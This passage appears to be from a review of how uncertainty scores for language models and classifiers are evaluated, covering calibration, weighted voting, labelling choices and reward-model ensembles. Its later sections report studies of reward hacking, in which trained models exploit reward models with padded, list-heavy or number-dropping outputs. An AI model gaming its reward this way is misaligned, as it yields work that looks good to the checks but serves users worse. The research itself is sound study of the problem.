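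Poor methods ranked more consistently across tasks and models than good ones. In 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, the worst five methods included two that measure how unusual the model's internal representation of an answer is. Testing on one task may therefore be a reasonable way to rule out methods for another, even if it can't identify the best one.

Correcting Humanity's Last Exam changed the rankings less. On the full set, the seven models with complete figures stayed in the same order of accuracy apart from one tie, and the order by calibration error changed only slightly. But those rankings compare models on one kind of test, and the faults lowered every model's score by a similar amount. The rankings are no reason to expect the same order on easier questions, where o3 went from first to last.

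### Choosing hard questions fairly

The safest test set is a random sample of the cases in which people will use the model. If errors are rare, this sample may have to be very large. Researchers can instead include extra hard cases without distorting the result, if they know how likely each case was to be chosen and weight it accordingly. In the running example, they could keep all 20 questions that another model failed and a random 20 of the other 80, counting each of the random 20 four times in every calculation. These 40 questions give, on average, the same accuracy and calibration as all 100, while half of the labelling effort goes to the hard ones. The weights make the estimates for easy questions less precise, but this is usually acceptable.

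Weighting can't repair Humanity's Last Exam, which discarded the questions that the models answered correctly and so has none of them to weight.

Evaluations should also report results by difficulty, because overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones can cancel out in an average. The measure of difficulty must be independent of the tested model's own answers, or a calibrated model will show the false hard-easy effect described earlier. LifeEval bases difficulty on life tables. For ordinary questions, researchers could use the share of people who answer correctly or the results of several other models, though models are less independent because they share mistakes. AUROC within each difficulty level then shows whether a method can tell correct answers from wrong ones, beyond telling easy questions from hard ones.

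Checks of the answer key should include questions the models got right as well as those they got wrong. Checking only the wrong answers can raise the models' scores but never lower them.

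## Whether better scores lead to better decisions

AUROC, selective risk and the other measures are based on the assumption that a method is more useful if it is certain when right and uncertain when wrong. This must be roughly true, since a score unrelated to correctness can't help anyone. But people use uncertainty scores for different decisions, and a score that suits one decision may be worthless for another.

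| Use | What the score has to separate |
|---|---|
| Withholding answers | Questions the model gets right from questions it gets wrong |
| Picking the best of several answers | Right from wrong answers to the same question |
| Choosing what to label | Doubt that more data would remove from doubt that would remain |
| Training a language model on rewards | Texts that the reward model overrates from all others |

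### Between questions and within a question

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues show the difference between the first two uses with a thought experiment in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025). A model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. Its confidence is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the AUROC is 0.95, and refusing the hard questions would raise accuracy from 50% to 95%. But if the model answers one question ten times and the user wants the best answer, the score can't help, because it is the same for all ten.

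Real scores are much less useful for deciding which answers to withhold than the one in this example. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model with well-calibrated confidence that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut the error rate to 5%, it has to discard more than half of its correct answers. The user would then receive fewer than 40 of every 100 answers.

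How well withholding works also depends on the model's accuracy. In the ImageNet comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, the two evidential methods had the best AUROC but made more mistakes, so they no longer led when methods were compared by the accuracy of the answers left after withholding. Nearly all the other methods scored about the same on this measure, so someone who only wants to withhold answers from a network like those tested gains little by switching methods.

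### Weighted votes

A common way to improve a language model's answers is to sample several and take the most frequent one. Taubenfeld and colleagues also count votes, but give more weight to answers with higher confidence. They tested this on nine models and four sets of reasoning questions, measuring confidence in four ways. Two were the model's ratings of its own answer, one limited to 0 or 1 and one from 0 to 100. The third was the probability the model assigned to the whole response. The fourth, P(True), was the probability the model assigned to "1" when asked to rate its answer 0 or 1.

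| Source of confidence | Within-question separation | ECE | Brier score | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.187 | 10% |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.173 | 30% |
| Probability of the response | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.192 | 31% |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 0.030 | 0.182 | 46% |

Within-question separation is how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question. The last column gives the number of ordinary votes needed to match the accuracy of ten weighted votes, which is 18.6 for P(True).

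The rating of 0 or 1 has almost perfect calibration and saves the fewest samples, so choosing by ECE would have picked the worst method for this use. Within-question separation puts all four methods in the right order, which is encouraging, but a measure would do that by luck one time in 24. The results also don't show that good calibration is a bad sign, since P(True) comes second on both ECE and the Brier score.

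*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller test. With 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano, weighting votes by stated confidence beat a plain majority on eight classification tasks, and a score from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. However, the model stated its confidence only in the weighted versions, so asking for it may have changed some answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for confidence after the model had finished answering.

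### A perfect order that loses the vote

Even scores that perfectly separate correct from wrong answers to a question don't guarantee a better decision. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with five answers to one question. Four give the same wrong answer and have a weight of 1 each, and the fifth is correct and has a weight of 2. The scores order the answers perfectly, but the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by 4 to 2. Giving the weight of 2 to one of the wrong answers instead would make the order much worse without changing the winner.

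The outcome of the vote depends on the size of the weights, which AUROC doesn't measure. Taubenfeld and colleagues turn a confidence c into a weight proportional to e^(c/T), where T is a constant that they tune on separate data. If the correct answer has confidence 2 and the others have confidence 1, the correct answer's vote counts e^(1/T) times as much as each of the other votes. At T = 1 this ratio is 2.7, and the wrong answer still wins. At T = 0.5 it is 7.4, and the correct answer wins. In their experiments, tuning T raised the saving with P(True) from 32% to 46% without changing the scores or their order.

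### Token-level certainty measured both ways

Zhou and colleagues used the same answers to measure separation between questions and within questions. They used *token-level certainty*, or how strongly a model favours its first choice for each token (piece of text), averaged over the response. Five models answered competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions many times each. The best of the four certainty scores was the gap between the log probabilities of the most likely and twentieth most likely tokens.

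The within-question measure is an AUROC computed separately for each question and averaged across questions. The between-question measure uses pairs of questions with different success rates. It is the share of pairs in which the question the model answers correctly more often also has the higher average certainty. Random guessing would score 0.5 on either measure. The last column below shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from weighting the votes of 256 answers by certainty.

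| Model | Within questions | Between questions | Majority vote | Change with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 | 75.4% | +0.7 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 | 62.1% | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 | 79.6% | +1.5 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 | 0.732 | 91.4% | +0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 | 85.0% | −0.2 |

Certainty separates questions better than it separates answers to the same question, with averages of 0.740 and 0.615. An ordinary AUROC over all answers is 0.799, which doesn't reflect the weaker within-question result because about 99% of its pairs compare answers to different questions. Part of the difference between the two averages comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. Without those questions, the between-question average falls to 0.666, and the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero.

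The three models with the best within-question separation gained from weighted votes, and the other two gained almost nothing. Within-question separation may explain the difference, but the two that gained little were also the most accurate, so they had less room to improve. Five models are too few to tell these explanations apart.

A model's certainty over the first 1,000 tokens of a response indicates how hard the question is for the model, but it barely predicts whether that particular answer will be right. Certainty over the final tokens predicts this better. Zhou and colleagues therefore used early certainty to decide how many answers to sample and late certainty to weight the votes. They stopped sampling once 32 answers had begun with high certainty, or after 256 answers in total.

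| Sampling | Voting | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 256 answers | Majority | 78.71% | 100% |
| Early certainty sets the number | Majority | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Early certainty sets the number | Weighted by late certainty | 79.54% | 17.6% |

Separation between questions produced nearly all of the saving, and the weaker separation within questions added 1.1 points of accuracy. A developer with only the pooled AUROC would not have known to use different parts of the response for the two decisions.

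### Doubt that more labels would remove

A case that a model is likely to get wrong is not always worth paying to label. Suppose an ensemble of two classifiers tells cats from dogs. On one blurred photograph, both classifiers give each animal 50%. On another, one gives cat 99% and the other gives dog 99%. The averaged prediction is 50% for each animal in both cases, with an entropy of 1 bit, so a test against correctness treats the two photographs alike. A standard formula splits this entropy into the average of the classifiers' own entropies, which represents ambiguity in the image, and a remainder, which represents what the model has yet to learn. These parts are 1 and 0 bits for the first photograph, and 0.08 and 0.92 bits for the second. Labeling the second photograph would therefore be more useful, since it would correct one of the classifiers, while a label for the first would teach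 them little.

In practice, this split doesn't work well. Mucsányi and colleagues computed both parts with twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations between them of 0.78 to 0.99, so choosing images by either part would produce much the same list. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rare in the training data, but they estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

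The researchers suggest combining two separate methods instead. The *Mahalanobis* method measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. Its scores were the best at detecting distorted images and had a correlation of only 0.15 with the ordinary network's uncertainty. It was also very poor at predicting errors on ordinary images, so anyone choosing by AUROC against correctness would have rejected it. But it led because it was the only method fitted to distortions of that strength, and the lead vanished with stronger ones. The researchers also didn't run the direct test, which would be to label the chosen images and retrain the model.

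Gleave and Irving (2022) explored using ensembles of reward models to choose which examples to label. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the results were negative, and that Gleave and Irving suspected this was because all the ensemble members shared one pretrained model.

### Penalizing uncertain rewards

Reward models can be used to measure how uncertainty scores affect a final product. A developer can use a reward model to pick the best of *n* responses, or to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Either way, the process favours responses that the reward model overrates. Eventually the reward keeps rising while real quality falls, which researchers call *overoptimization* or *reward hacking*. If the uncertainty score is high on overrated responses, subtracting it from the reward should help.

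Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with ensembles of five reward models. A larger reward model played the part of human judgement, so the researchers could measure "true" quality throughout. They compared three ways of combining the five rewards: the mean, the lowest, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from a single formula,

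adjusted reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest reward. In between, the formula is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Suppose one member of the ensemble greatly overrates response X:

| Rule | X: rewards 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Y: all five rewards 1.8 | Choice |
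|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.8 | X |
| Lowest | 1.0 | 1.8 | Y |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.0 | 1.8 | Y |
| Full formula, β = 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Y |

The variance rule puts X below even its lowest reward, because it penalizes surprisingly high and surprisingly low rewards alike.

Coste and colleagues found that ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% when used to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. With a quarter of the training labels reversed to imitate disagreement among people, the gain was up to about 75%. All three rules achieved gains of about this size, including the plain mean, which does not use uncertainty, so much of the benefit came from averaging out the members' errors. The clearest evidence for the penalty is that with reversed labels, the mean eventually overoptimized, while the other two rules did not.

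In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which lowered quality considerably. Disagreement within the ensemble grew by only about 20% during training with the variance rule, compared with about 150% with the mean, so the variance rule kept the model away from responses on which the reward models disagreed.

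### Errors on which every member agrees

Eisenstein and colleagues obtained less favourable results with real human preferences. They built some ensembles from reward models that shared one pretrained model and others from models pretrained separately. In a test on summaries, the response picked by a single reward model beat the unoptimized model's response 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for the one with separate pretraining. Both ensembles used the plain mean of their members' scores, which usually did as well, or nearly as well, as any rule that penalized disagreement. The main exception was with smaller reward models on the same summaries, where the rules that penalized disagreement did slightly better.

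The researchers also found five kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not stop. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers, which leaves less to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble gave higher rewards to outputs with these changes, so among the four outcomes these predictions count as certain and wrong. Because the members disagreed little, a penalty on disagreement would have had little effect.

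Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to training, which moves the responses far from anything in the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same mistaken way. An ordinary test set contains few such responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is badly overrated and the uncertainty score misses it. This would hardly affect the AUROC on a test of 1,000 cases. A sample of 16 responses would include such a response only 1.6% of the time, but a sample of 12,500 would almost certainly include one, and the reward model would then probably choose it.

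### Whether test scores predict the gains

For weighted voting, Taubenfeld and colleagues linked scores on an isolated test to gains in practice. The reward-model studies do not establish this link. *RewardUQ* points out that earlier work looked only at the final language model and did not analyse the uncertainty itself, even when it compared several methods. *RewardUQ* ranks methods by its own score but does not train a language model on any of them.

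Eisenstein and colleagues' results give reason not to assume that better scores lead to better decisions. Their largest reward models for summaries had an average accuracy of 71.4% with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so they were hard to distinguish by accuracy on an ordinary test. Yet two of them with separate pretraining chose a different best summary out of 16 more than half the time. These results concern rewards rather than uncertainty scores, but testing uncertainty on the same kind of data would also fail to reveal such differences.

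Newer work hasn't settled whether better scores lead to better decisions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a training method that compares each response's reward with the average of its group. In the paper's example, a padded response gets a reward of 20 and a helpful one gets 8. The group average is 9, so training would discourage the helpful response. The paper's reward model predicts a range for each reward, and responses with wide ranges have less influence on training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a similar discount that also accounts for disagreement among the people who labelled the data.

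Pan and colleagues state in their abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments only test the reward model. They measure how well each method predicts the dataset's ratings on the half of the test cases it is most certain about. Their method does best on all three datasets. On UltraFeedback, for example, it explains 79.4% of the variance, compared with 77.0% for the best rival. But each method makes its own predictions and is tested on a different half, so the lead may not come from better uncertainty estimates. They leave broader tests of language models trained with the method to future work.

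A direct test would be to rank several uncertainty methods on held-out preference pairs, train a language model with each, and check whether the trained models rank in the same order. All the methods would have to adjust the same underlying rewards, so that only the uncertainty differed. The comparison should include the plain mean, because it accounts for much of the gain in the older experiments.

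### What people learn from a model's wording

A good uncertainty score can also fail to help because users never see it. Chatbots usually don't show one, so people have to judge confidence from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation but not its internal confidence. The study used GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia.

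People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Their confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the *discrimination gap*. In one illustration, the model's confidence in its answer is 46% and the reader's is 95%. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

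A second experiment varied the wording of the explanations, using three levels of expressed confidence and three lengths. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the true accuracy, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The answers and scores were the same, so the improvement came from telling people how confident the model was, which the ordinary explanations had left out.

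The size of the effect may differ in everyday use because the researchers chose questions spread evenly across levels of model confidence. A model that is confident about nearly everything would give its users fewer useful warnings. Better probability estimates also don't necessarily lead to better decisions. The experiment with city photographs did measure decisions, but it varied only the average level of displayed confidence. An experiment could test the value of separation itself by showing two groups the same answers with equally well-calibrated confidence, but with a higher AUROC for one group, and comparing how often each group accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.
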